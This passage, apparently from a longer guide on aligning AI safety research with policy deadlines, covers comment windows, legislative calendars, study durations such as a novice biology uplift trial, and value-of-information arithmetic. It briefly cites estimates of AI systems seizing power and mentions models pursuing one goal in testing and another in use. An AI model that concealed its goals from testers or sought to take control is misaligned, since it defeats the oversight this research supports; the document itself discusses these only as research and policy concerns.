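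Comment windows vary in length. The White House accepted responses to its Action Plan request for about five weeks, from 6 February to 15 March 2025, according to NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. NIST (2026) opened a 60-day window on 7 August for comments on TEVV-Athlon, its framework for testing and evaluating AI.

| Document | Stage | Comment window | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
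| AI Action Plan | Before drafting | 6 February to 15 March 2025 | 37 days |
| NIST request on AI agents | Before drafting | 8 January to 9 March 2026 | 60 days |
| NIST benchmark guidelines | Draft | 30 January to 31 March 2026 | 60 days |
| NIST TEVV-Athlon framework | Draft | 7 August to 6 October 2026 | 60 days |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Draft | 9 November to 18 December 2026 | 39 days |
| NIST uplift guidelines | Draft | 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 90 days |

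The expert survey took about two months longer than even the longest of these windows. The interval before publication also varies. The White House released the Action Plan 130 days after comments closed. NITRD (2025) noted that officials would consider the same responses when they updated the national strategic plan for AI research, so a submission can have a second, unplanned use.

### A state legislature's year

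Most US state legislatures convene in January. Some finish within a few months, others sit for much of the year, and a few hold regular sessions only every other year. Each chamber usually publishes its deadlines before or soon after the session opens, so a researcher can record most of the year's dates at the start.

Work on a bill often begins before then. Sponsors look for ideas in the summer and autumn, and legislative lawyers turn them into text before the deadline for introducing bills, which commonly falls in the first weeks of the session. A finding that would change a bill's whole approach, such as evidence that developers can easily evade a particular kind of threshold, is most useful in the autumn, because by February the sponsor may have announced the bill and recruited supporters.

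Committee hearings come next and are the main public opportunity to present evidence, but notice is sometimes only a few days, and committees may want written testimony beforehand. Staff write their analysis of the bill at about the same time. A researcher should have a one-page summary ready when the bill goes to committee and send it to staff without waiting for a hearing date. In many states a bill that costs money also has to pass a finance committee, where an estimate of what an audit or a reporting system would cost may matter more than a study of AI risk.

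Many legislatures set a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must pass the chamber where it began. A bill that misses it is usually dead for the session, although legislators can sometimes revive its contents by adding them to another bill. Bills that pass go through committee again in the other chamber, which gives researchers another chance to present late findings. The last weeks of the session are less predictable, because leaders settle the remaining disputes in private and amendments can appear with little warning.

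Suppose a chamber must pass its own bills by the end of May, and a committee will hear the relevant bill in mid-April. If staff need evidence two weeks before the hearing, the effective deadline is the beginning of April. A finding that misses it could still go to the second chamber's committee, perhaps in June.

After the final vote, the governor has a limited time to sign or veto. In states with two-year sessions, a bill that stalls in the first year can often continue in the second, which gives researchers several months to address whatever objection held it up.

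### Do comments change anything?

When officials invite comments, they accept that the comments might change the result, but there is little evidence on how often this happens with AI policy. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the AI Action Plan with the responses to the request that preceded it. NITRD counted 10,068 responses, and the IAPP focused on the roughly 755 that it attributed to organisations and academics.

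The plan included several of the organisations' common requests: investment in AI education, more energy and data-centre capacity, and cooperation between government and industry. Many had also supported NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the plan gave NIST a good deal of work but ordered changes to the framework. It left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which were also common requests. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in had raised copyright. Some of the plan's main priorities, including its campaign against "woke AI", had interested only a few of the organisations.

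A sceptic would say that officials accepted the comments they already agreed with. Under the January 2025 order, they already had to remove barriers to American AI leadership, and the plan's education section cited in support executive orders that the president had already signed. The plan did not mention copyright, despite thousands of comments about it. The IAPP's comparison cannot show whether the sceptic is right, because a theme that appears in both the comments and the plan could have come from either the public or the White House. It also compared broad themes, so it could not detect whether a study had changed one sentence.

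NIST's request about agents raises similar doubts. According to the official summary, commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. NIST had written much the same in the background section of its notice, two months before the responses were due. Respondents who worked in the field may have agreed because it was true, but officials learned little from their agreement that they had not already assumed.

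Comments on technical guidance may have more influence, because NIST staff asked specifically for errors and missing practices in the benchmark draft, and an agency can correct a definition much more easily than it can reverse a president's policy. A proper test would compare the draft with the final version and trace each change to a comment. This will be hard for outsiders, because CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback, although the emails may be subject to public disclosure.

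The uncertainty matters little to a team that already has a relevant result, since a careful response takes a few weeks at most and the people who write the next draft may notice the work. It matters much more to a team that would run a study only to submit it, because there is no clear case in either the Action Plan or the agent request of a single finding changing the text.

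## How long AI safety studies take

Whether a comment window is long enough depends on the study a team has in mind. Papers from 2024 to 2026 often contain enough dates to estimate how long each type of study takes. These estimates are usually too low because authors seldom record when they decided to do the work.

Document comparisons, in which researchers collect existing texts and code them by common rules, are the quickest studies. For *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 evaluations of generative AI in two days, using an AI model to help find sources and check calculations. The audit was this fast partly because no second person screened the studies. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records for papers that tested language models and posted their results within two months of the last paper they covered. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab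 and Loucif (2026) needed up to three months for a similar exercise with 11,628 records in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*.

A model evaluation, in which a team gives a model tasks and scores its answers, can also be quick if the tasks already exist. The 14 preprints in Iacono's sample came out a median of 56 days after the release of the newest model they tested. That limits how long the teams could have spent on that model, but they may have started creating the tasks much earlier.

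Studies that need human participants take longer. The expert survey described earlier took at least five months. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a controlled trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, took about as long. Programmers chose tasks from their own projects and worked on them with or without AI, so METR did not have to equip a laboratory or design materials.

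Laboratory trials are slower. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested only ten people, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The pilot probably grew out of an evaluation that OpenAI announced with the laboratory in mid-2024, about a year and a half before the paper. The team switched models after early sessions because the first, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of this kind, followed 153 novices.

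A measurement series repeats the same measurement over several years to track change. The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, came out in October 2023, and the third came out in December 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between the second and third editions.

| Type of study | Example | Earliest known date | Made public | Interval |
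|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document comparison | Iacono | 17 July 2026 (data cutoff) | 27 July 2026 | 10 days |
| Document comparison | Gringras and Salahshoor | 1 April 2026 (last papers covered) | May 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Document comparison | Bin Tareaf and colleagues | June 2026 (last papers covered) | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Model evaluation | 14 preprints audited by Iacono | Release of newest model tested | Posting of preprint | 56 days (median) |
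| Expert survey | 76 experts on safety measures | 14 June 2024 (workshop) | 14 November 2024 | 5 months |
| Controlled trial | METR's programmers | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| Controlled trial | Hong and colleagues | 26 June 2025 (first session) | 18 February 2026 | 8 months |
| Controlled trial | Los Alamos pilot | Mid-2024 (announcement) | 15 December 2025 | About 17 months |
| Measurement series | Transparency index | October 2023 (first edition) | December 2025 (third edition) | 26 months |

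Most of the comment windows described so far lasted between two weeks and two months. A small document comparison fits into two weeks if someone can start immediately. Two months is enough for a larger one, or for running an existing test on a new model. The surveys and trials in the table take too long for these windows, and even a faster trial would fit only if the team had prepared most of it beforehand.

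### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but it was unclear whether this helped anyone in a laboratory. One group had an AI model and the other had only the internet, a design the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the gold standard for measuring how useful a model is to someone doing science.

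The team recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group's models lacked the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in.

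Participants attempted five tasks during 39 four-hour laboratory sessions held over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had made them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). Models often gave them incorrect sequences and the wrong reagents.

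Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

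In a survey accompanying the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual share. Their 12% forecast for the internet group was also too high. The trial therefore gave officials information they could not have obtained by asking experts, although so few participants succeeded that it may have missed a moderate effect.

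### Where the months went

In a post for METR (2026), published the day after the preprint, one of the trial's authors estimates that the trial needed the dedicated attention of four people for more than a year. The author lists designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants as the time-consuming parts. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the author thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run complicated operations, is a bigger obstacle than money.

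The post does not give the length of each step, but the other dates set a minimum for the time before the first session. That session took place on 26 June 2025, and the preprint is dated 18 February 2026, 237 days later. Even if the year covers the whole project up to publication, at least four months of it must have come before the first session. If it covers only the time before that session, the project began before the summer of 2024.

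Several people outside the team had to agree before work could start. An ethics board approved the protocol and every later amendment, and a separate committee reviewed biological safety. Hong and colleagues also consulted an advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security, who assessed whether publishing the results would itself be risky. They publicly registered their main design before participants began.

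The laboratory phase took 57 days. On the second day, the team relaxed the standard for moving on from the first task, accurate pipetting, because too few people were meeting it. The AI group gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the phase ended. Adding these models kept the trial more up to date, but the result reflects a changing mixture of models.

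The longest documented stage was the 180 days between the last session and publication, more than three times the length of the laboratory phase. During those months, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in producing the virus, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. They did this before learning which group each participant had been in, so that they could not choose a threshold that favoured either group. They also had to analyse the tasks step by step, build the pooled model and get the advisory board's permission to publish.

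A second trial should be faster, as the METR author argues, because the tasks and procedures now exist. But even in the unusually long 90-day comment window for NIST's draft guidelines on uplift, the laboratory phase alone would have taken 57 days. A team with approvals and participants already in place would have had 33 days left for analysis and writing, which took Hong and colleagues 180 days.

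### Journals, conferences and preprints

Hong and colleagues released the trial as a preprint, so none of these months were spent on peer review. A journal would probably have added about half a year. Gringras and Salahshoor use 180 days as the typical time from submission to publication in the fields they audited, which include medicine, law and education. For ophthalmology articles published in 2020, the median time from submission was 118 days to acceptance and 161 days to publication. Primary care journals took an average of 243 days from submission to publication. At the ophthalmology median, a journal that received the biology trial on the day of the preprint would have published it at the end of July 2026, thirteen months after the first session.

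Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed calendars. NeurIPS, one of the largest, closed submissions for its 2025 meeting in mid-May, announced decisions in mid-September and met in early December. ICLR, another large conference, closed submissions in late September 2025, announced decisions in late January 2026 and met in late April. Both took about four months from deadline to decision and seven from deadline to meeting. A team that misses a deadline by a week may have to wait months for the next suitable conference.

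Posting a preprint saves nearly all of this time. In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues posted *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of novices doing biology tasks on a computer. Officials could read it about two months before the ICLR meeting, whose website also lists the paper.

Officials sometimes accept preprints, as NIST did in its request about AI agents, but that doesn't mean they will rely on them. NIST's staff can judge a technical result for themselves, whereas a legislator defending a disputed clause may have to answer an opponent who points out that no journal has reviewed the evidence.

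Researchers can weaken that objection. Hong and colleagues publicly recorded their main design before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. Anyone can compare those records with the preprint and see what changed. An official who can't wait for peer review can at least confirm that the team did not invent its main measure after seeing the results.

### How results age as models change

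A team also has to allow for a second clock, because developers go on releasing models while a study is under way. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. The arithmetic is:

number of doublings = age of the model ÷ doubling time

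growth in task length = 2 raised to the number of doublings

If a result appears when the tested model is eight months old, two doublings have passed, so the newest models can do tasks about four times as long. The biology trial roughly fits this case. It came out almost eight months after its first session, and its first participants used models that were already several weeks or months old.

| Age when the result appears | Case | Doublings | Growth in task length |
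|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | Median preprint in Iacono's sample | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 8 months | Biology trial, counted from its first session | 2 | 4 times |
| 395 days | Median journal article in Iacono's sample | 3.2 | 9 times |
| 21 months | Median randomised trial in medicine (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 5.3 | 38 times |

These figures are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that rate, an eight-month-old model would be 2.7 doublings behind. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) warns that METR's method will be hard to extend beyond the longest tasks available, which take people about 30 hours, and that the time a person needs for a task may not be the best measure of its difficulty.

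METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so a fourfold increase in task length does not mean that novices would do four times better in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to more than 17%, but the trial released the same month found no clear benefit in laboratory work. The doubling time is more useful for flagging results that may be out of date than for adjusting them.

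#### Slow studies or old models

Researchers disagree about how much of the lag between a model's release and the publication of studies on it is unavoidable. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the average medical study in early 2023 appeared about four months after the release of the newest model it named. By mid-2026 the gap was 18 months. The median gap was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints.

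Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag between randomised trials and current models more to the choice of model than to the time trials take. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% used a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other study designs. If they are right, researchers could close much of the gap by choosing newer models, without working any faster.

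The conclusion goes further than the data allow. A team that chose a new model in 2023 and published two years later may well have ended up with a discontinued family because the trial was slow, but the analysis would still attribute this to the choice of model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that only 22 randomised trials named a family still in development, so the comparison could easily miss a delay of some months.

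Gringras and Salahshoor provide better evidence that the choice of model matters. They compared the best model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing, using a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was already 10.45 points before any delay in publication, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the larger figure may be an overestimate. Both figures suggest that researchers often start with a model weaker than the strongest available, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier to use.

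A researcher can avoid that part of the problem by choosing the model as late as possible and designing the study so that a newer one can replace it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both changes in model version and short duration as threats to a trial's conclusions. A brief trial cannot show how people adapt to AI or come to depend on it, so a team that shortens its trial to keep up with new releases may miss these effects.

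The METR author proposes running trials like the biology one every six months, with quicker benchmark tests in between. If results still came out 180 days after the last session, the latest published result would describe models that participants had last used six to twelve months earlier. Cutting the analysis to two months would reduce that lag to between two and eight months, so faster analysis might be as valuable as more frequent trials.

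#### Findings that age slowly

Some findings hold long after the models studied have been replaced. Iacono distinguishes a model's age from a claim's currency, which is how well the evidence still supports the claim after models change, and sorts claims by how sensitive they are to new releases. Scores, rankings and statements that AI cannot do something are the most sensitive. On one set of programming problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% and its successor GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the testing methods also differed. Findings about the kinds of error models make may hold even when scores change, and findings about people and institutions often last longer still. Iacono presents this as a proposal and has not tested how fast each type of claim ages.

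Some of the biology trial's findings will stay useful longer than others. The 5.2% completion rate was measured with models from mid-2025 and will be of little use in judging their successors. The internet group's results should last longer, because those participants used no AI. The METR author notes that experts had disagreed about how much novices could do unaided, and that a 15-point improvement in a future trial, for example, will now be easier to interpret. The tasks and the step-by-step scoring can also be reused with any model. The internet group's results will eventually become outdated too, as online instructions improve and novices arrive with more experience of AI.

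Reassuring findings go out of date faster than alarming ones. Hong and colleagues' figure of 2.62 is a reassuring upper bound, but it applies only to the models and users they studied. Officials who cite it as a limit on what AI can do for novices should therefore give its date.

A trend can stay useful longer than the individual scores in it, because a new model adds a point without making the earlier ones wrong. This holds only while the tests are hard enough to tell models apart. Researchers can also extend a trend backwards by testing old models, but only while those models are available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) compared the publication dates of 5,242 biomedical papers with the dates on which developers retired the models they used. It counted open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, as never retired. A team planning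 to track a trend for a long time has good reason to include at least one open-weight model.

Careful wording can also extend a finding's useful life. Iacono notes that a statement that a named model achieved 68% in September 2024 remains true, while a statement that language models achieve 68% may soon be false. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. In the medical studies that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, only half of the randomised trials that named a model specified the version tested. A year later, an official reading a trial that omitted the version cannot tell how outdated the tested model is.

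## Deciding whether to aim a study at a deadline

Most surveys and trials take longer than a comment window, so a team hoping to inform a particular rule has to decide whether to aim for the deadline. A quick study will probably be ready in time but may persuade nobody, while a slower one may be more convincing but arrive after the rule's text can no longer be changed. Economists and statisticians compare such options by their value of information, which is the expected gain from the better decision a finding makes possible, minus the cost of getting the finding.

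### What makes a finding valuable

A finding is useful for a decision only if it could change what someone does. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) illustrates this with a planner who must choose between a message about safety and one about effectiveness. There is a 60% chance that the audience is sensitive to safety. If it is, the safety message gains 12 points and the effectiveness message gains 6. If it isn't, the safety message gains 4 and the effectiveness message gains 9.

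Without more information, the planner should choose the safety message, which gains 8.8 points on average against 7.2 for the other. A study that revealed the type of audience would let the planner switch messages in the 40% of cases where the other message gains 5 points more, raising the average gain to 10.8. The study is therefore worth 2 points before its cost. If the safety message were better for both audiences, even a perfectly accurate study would be worth nothing, because the planner would never switch.

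That planner was certain to receive the result in time and to read it. A researcher working to a legislative calendar can't count on either, so the expression needs two more chances:

value of the study = (p × r × c × G) + L − K

Here p is the chance that the study is ready by the effective deadline, r is the chance that the people deciding on the text read it, and c is the chance that the result changes their choice. G is the gain from the better choice, L is the finding's value at later decisions, and K is the cost. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so c applies only to officials who have read the finished study. Because the chances multiply, if each is one half, the chance of any gain at this decision is one in eight.

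*Value of Information* (2017) explains that no study can be worth more than perfect information. A team can therefore do a quick check by assuming that its study will be ready in time, that everyone will read it and that it will settle the question. If the cost would still exceed the benefit, the study is not worth doing.

### Estimating the terms

The best way to estimate p is to look at how long similar studies took and count how many would have met the deadline. Their average duration doesn't show how many would have been late. *Key Factors Influencing Use of Immunization Cost Evidence in Country Planning*, an account of work in Indonesia, Tanzania and Vietnam, reports that research delays made the team finish too late for Indonesia's 2020 to 2024 development plan. The team concluded that faster work with a smaller sample is sometimes acceptable.

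Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, modelled the trade-off between speed and precision in toxicity tests of hypothetical chemicals. They compared a rough test that takes one year with a precise one that takes five years and costs a thousand times as much. The regulator in their model acts only when fairly sure that the risk exceeds a set limit. In the scenario with the most uncertainty about toxicity, the precise test was worth $36.7 billion and the rough one $31.4 billion if both gave results immediately. After counting the harm done while the regulator waited, the rough test was worth more, at $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion for the precise one. When toxicity was less uncertain at the outset, the precise test was worth more despite the delay.

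The regulator in the model waits for the test to finish before deciding, so each year of delay removes part of the benefit. But a legislature votes whether or not the study is finished, so a finding that comes a week late can lose all of p × r × c × G.

The evidence on r is more encouraging. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors would pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs after learning them. In one experiment, mayors were told about studies showing that reminder letters to taxpayers work. Their municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters when the researchers checked 15 to 24 months later. According to Columbia Business School, the session took place at a national convention of municipalities and ended with a printed policy brief.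 Reminder letters are cheap and few people oppose them, so research on a disputed clause about AI developers would probably persuade fewer readers.

Researchers are most likely to overestimate c. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that US city departments had run between 2015 and 2019, mostly of letters and emails to residents. The departments had taken part in the research, so they had far more reason to know the results than most officials do. Even so, they adopted a tested intervention after only 27% of the trials. The rate was 30% for trials with a clearly positive result and 25% for those with no effect or a harmful one. The adoption rate therefore overstates c, because departments often adopted interventions that had failed. A good result raised adoption by about five points, a difference that could be due to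 chance.

Whether a communication already existed mattered far more than the strength of the evidence. Departments adopted 67% of the changes to existing communications and 12% of the new communications. DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia is the main reason, since staff can easily change something they already send. The same may hold for AI rules. A finding that corrects a paragraph in an existing NIST framework probably has a higher c than one that would require a new office, although nobody has tested this.

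G is the hardest term to estimate. Hagiwara and colleagues could value each life saved at $8.8 million and multiply by an estimated risk, but researchers disagree widely about the probability of severe harm from AI and about how much any one clause would reduce it. G often cancels out, though. When a team compares studies aimed at the same decision, and the better choice would be the same for each, the ranking before costs depends only on p, r and c. G still matters when the team asks whether any of the studies justifies its cost.

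A study's later value is also hard to estimate. *Documenting HIV research-utilization activities, outputs and outcomes* describes a study in Namibia whose results a health organisation used before they were presented at a national meeting, but notes that other findings take years or decades to be used. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found 23 papers that measured the lag between health research and its use, but few were comparable because they measured different things from different starting points. A team can at least list the upcoming decisions it already knows about and ask whether the finding would still be current for each.

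A study takes money and staff time and, most importantly, keeps those people from doing another study. The biology trial described earlier took about four people more than a year.

### An invented example

Suppose officials must settle a clause in five months and a team can do one of three studies. All the numbers are made up. The better choice is worth 100 units, everyone reads whatever is ready (r = 1), and the team ignores costs and later decisions for now. The deadline slips by four months or more with probability s.

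| Study | Chance ready if the date holds | Chance ready if it slips | Chance it changes the choice | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document comparison | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| Expert survey | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 4.8 + 2.4s |
| Controlled trial | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.25 + 16.25s |

The survey is worth 0.60 × 0.08 × 100 = 4.8 if the date holds and 0.90 × 0.08 × 100 = 7.2 if it slips. If the probability of a slip is s, the survey's expected value is 4.8(1 − s) + 7.2s = 4.8 + 2.4s. The trial is worth 1.25 if the date holds and 17.5 if it slips, so its expected value is 1.25 + 16.25s.

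If the date is certain to hold, the document comparison and the survey are almost equal and the trial is far behind. The trial overtakes the survey when:

1.25 + 16.25s > 4.8 + 2.4s

s > 3.55 ÷ 13.85, or about 26%

If the deadline has a 10% chance of slipping, the survey is worth 5.0 and the trial 2.9. At 50%, the survey is worth 6.0 and the trial 9.4. A team considering a trial therefore needs to know how often the institution misses its deadlines and by how long. The EU Code of Practice was due in May 2025 and came out in July. That delay of about two months would have been too short to help the trial in this example.

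The 26% figure depends heavily on the other guesses. The example assumes that a trial is about three times as likely as a survey to change the choice, which is generous given how little the strength of evidence mattered in US cities. If the trial's chance of changing the choice were 0.15 instead of 0.25, it would be the better option only when s was above 55%. If officials found the trial no more persuasive than the survey, it would never be the better option.

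The best choice also depends on what each study costs. If the document comparison costs 0.5 units, the survey 1.5 and the trial 5, the document comparison is best until the chance of slipping, s, reaches about 40%, the survey is best from there to 51%, and the trial is best above that. A team that can't tell whether s is nearer 20% or 60% should be wary of relying on this calculation to choose a study.

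### What the model leaves out

The example treats a study as either ready or not. In practice, a trial may have interim results after five months, and a team could publish a quick document comparison while the trial continues. The example also keeps c constant when the date slips, although new AI models may appear during the delay and make the finding look outdated. Deadlines often slip because people are arguing about the text, which may make officials more eager for evidence or less willing to change their positions.

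The expression also doesn't account for findings that make the decision worse. A rushed study with a wrong answer would have a negative G, and it would do the most damage if everyone read it. Overlap with other teams matters too, because if three groups survey experts on the same clause, each survey is worth less.

The model also assumes that officials cannot wait. Sometimes they can, for example by leaving a threshold to later guidance. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, treat statistical significance as a choice between recommending a policy now and collecting more data first. They propose reporting an "A-value", the cost of waiting at which the two options break even. Calculating it takes only an estimate and its standard error, so a team with interim results could give it to officials alongside its finding. The A-value doesn't help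 when officials cannot delay the decision, such as when a session ends next week and nobody can extend it.

### When not to aim at a date

If the decision has already been made, finishing a study by the deadline won't change it. A draft may still be open for comment after a sponsor has promised the disputed clause to colleagues, or after an executive order has settled the question. The team should ask the staff responsible for the draft which options are still open. If they can name only one, the research may still help those who enforce or revise the rule, but there is no reason to rush it.

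A study can also fail because no result would change the policy decision. Before starting, the team can list the plausible results and ask an official how they would respond to each. If a committee will require outside audits however experts rate them, a survey on whether audits work would not affect its vote, but one on who should carry them out might. An official may not answer candidly, but vague answers about every result are a bad sign.

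Basic research questions are poorly suited to deadlines. Nobody can say when researchers will understand why a model pursues one goal in testing and another in use, so any estimate of p would be a guess. The answer would also matter to many rules over many years, so nearly all of its value is in L. Shortening the work to fit one consultation would give up most of that value for a small chance of influencing one rule.

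Some studies are worth doing only if they finish on time. *Systematic Process Framework for Conducting Implementation Science Research in Food Fortification Programs* advises that research meant to guide a programme may not be worth conducting if the team cannot analyse the data before managers decide. The same applies to a count of how many companies meet a proposed requirement, because it will be out of date by the next bill. Reusable work can still be useful after a missed deadline. The immunisation team missed the deadline for Indonesia's plan but found new uses for its cost data while finishing the analysis.

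### Is research the bottleneck?

Some people who want stronger AI rules think this calculation rests on a mistaken premise. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong in July 2026, argues that governments and companies already know of good safety measures and are not using them. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk. He acknowledges "skin in this game" and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

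Much of his evidence concerns measures nobody has put into practice. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would have scored 59%. Governments still do not require DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although specialists have recommended it for years. The author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He concludes that an extra person would do more good by talking to officials than by writing another paper.

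He thinks r and c in the expression are so low that better studies hardly matter. If only one in five officials in the invented example read anything, every value in the table would fall to a fifth of its size, and the survey would be worth about one unit. Doubling the readership to two in five would add as much as doubling the survey's chance of changing a reader's mind. It would also help every other study sent to those officials, which is a reason to favour advocacy.

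Some of his numbers are weaker than his argument. He reports about 3.6 researchers for each advocate in US AI governance and would prefer one to one, or even three advocates to each researcher. The count comes from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, and the ratio is weak evidence of what one more researcher or advocate would achieve. He also found the word "takeover" in only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI. A reader who classified the submissions with an AI model counted 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or similar concerns. The author replied that only about nine described outcomes such as extinction, and he added a caveat to the essay.

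He also relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how far political will could reduce the chance that AI systems seize power. In the essay's main text, the chance falls from about 45% at today's level of effort to about 7% under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction. The author kept the original figures but added a footnote that puts the chance under such an agreement at about 19%. Both figures are one person's judgement, and the gap between them shows how uncertain G is.

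Another commenter doubted that today's best practices are sufficient. The author answered that nobody will know until companies adopt them, because measures such as incident reporting and outside evaluations also produce the evidence needed to judge them. SaferAI's figures are consistent with both views. Companies fall short of what their competitors already do, but even the combined best practices would miss 41% of the score, and closing some of that gap may require new research.

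Another reply drew on an idea associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that plans become useful mainly after politics shifts. On that view, researchers should prepare proposals and wait. The author partly agreed, but thought that officials in a crisis would choose plans that had established advocates and came from people they already trusted. He admitted that his own organisation was too slow when Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, drew officials' attention to AI.

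The experiments with mayors and city departments partly support him. City departments often ignored good results, and many mayors acted only after someone told them about the research. But the session at the Brazilian convention worked by presenting a policy that researchers had already tested, and without those earlier studies the organisers would have had much less to tell the mayors.

His objection is strongest against studies meant to persuade a reluctant legislature to act, and weaker once a government has decided to write rules or guidance. When NIST asked how to limit what AI agents can do, its staff already wanted guidance but lacked details, which more advocacy would not have supplied. He himself favours research that turns political will into specific requirements, and demonstrations that leading models could be dangerously misaligned. He also recommends submitting to open consultations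 as a low-effort way to raise neglected risks. A team could accept most of his essay and still prepare evidence for the next comment window, while spending more time explaining it to officials in person.

### What deadlines do to basic research

Researchers who plan around deadlines may stop doing work that has no deadline. The model makes this easy, because a team can estimate a study's value at the next decision and will be tempted to set L at zero.

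Suppose the team in the invented example knows that officials will make a second, equally important decision ten months from now, and that both dates will hold. A trial started today has a 5% chance of being ready for the first decision and a 70% chance for the second, so it is worth 1.25 + 17.5 = 18.75. The survey is worth 4.8 + 7.2 = 12, so the trial is the better choice. A team that looked only at the first decision would choose the survey, because 4.8 is more than 1.25. Five months later it would face the same choice about the second decision and choose another survey, and it could repeat this for years without ever starting the trial.

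Deadlines also focus research on the systems that officials are regulating now. One commenter on the July essay expected continual learning, in which an AI system keeps learning after its release, to change how researchers need to measure danger. He worried that pressing governments to adopt today's evaluations might do harm if those evaluations don't work for such systems. Someone has to work out what to measure in these systems before officials ask, and officials are unlikely to request that work in a consultation.

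There is little direct evidence of how much deadlines have displaced basic AI safety work. Responding to a consultation with existing results takes a few weeks at most. The risk to basic work is greater when a funder judges every project by its usefulness for the next law, because all the teams it supports will then choose short studies for the same few dates. A funder can avoid this by setting aside money for work with no policy date and judging that work by whether it answers its research question.

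## Turning a pending bill into a research question

A team that has chosen a bill needs a research question whose answer could change the bill's wording. Whether advanced AI is dangerous is too broad a question, because a legislator who already believes it is must still decide what number of days, company size and starting date to write into the bill, often with little evidence.

The team can start with a clause that is still disputed and find the number or factual assumption behind it. The reasons for a number are seldom in the bill itself, but committee staff sometimes explain them in their pre-hearing analysis, and supporters and opponents do in their letters. Next, the team writes down which results would give a drafter reason to change the clause and what the new wording would be. It then designs the smallest study that could distinguish between those results.

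### Three clauses

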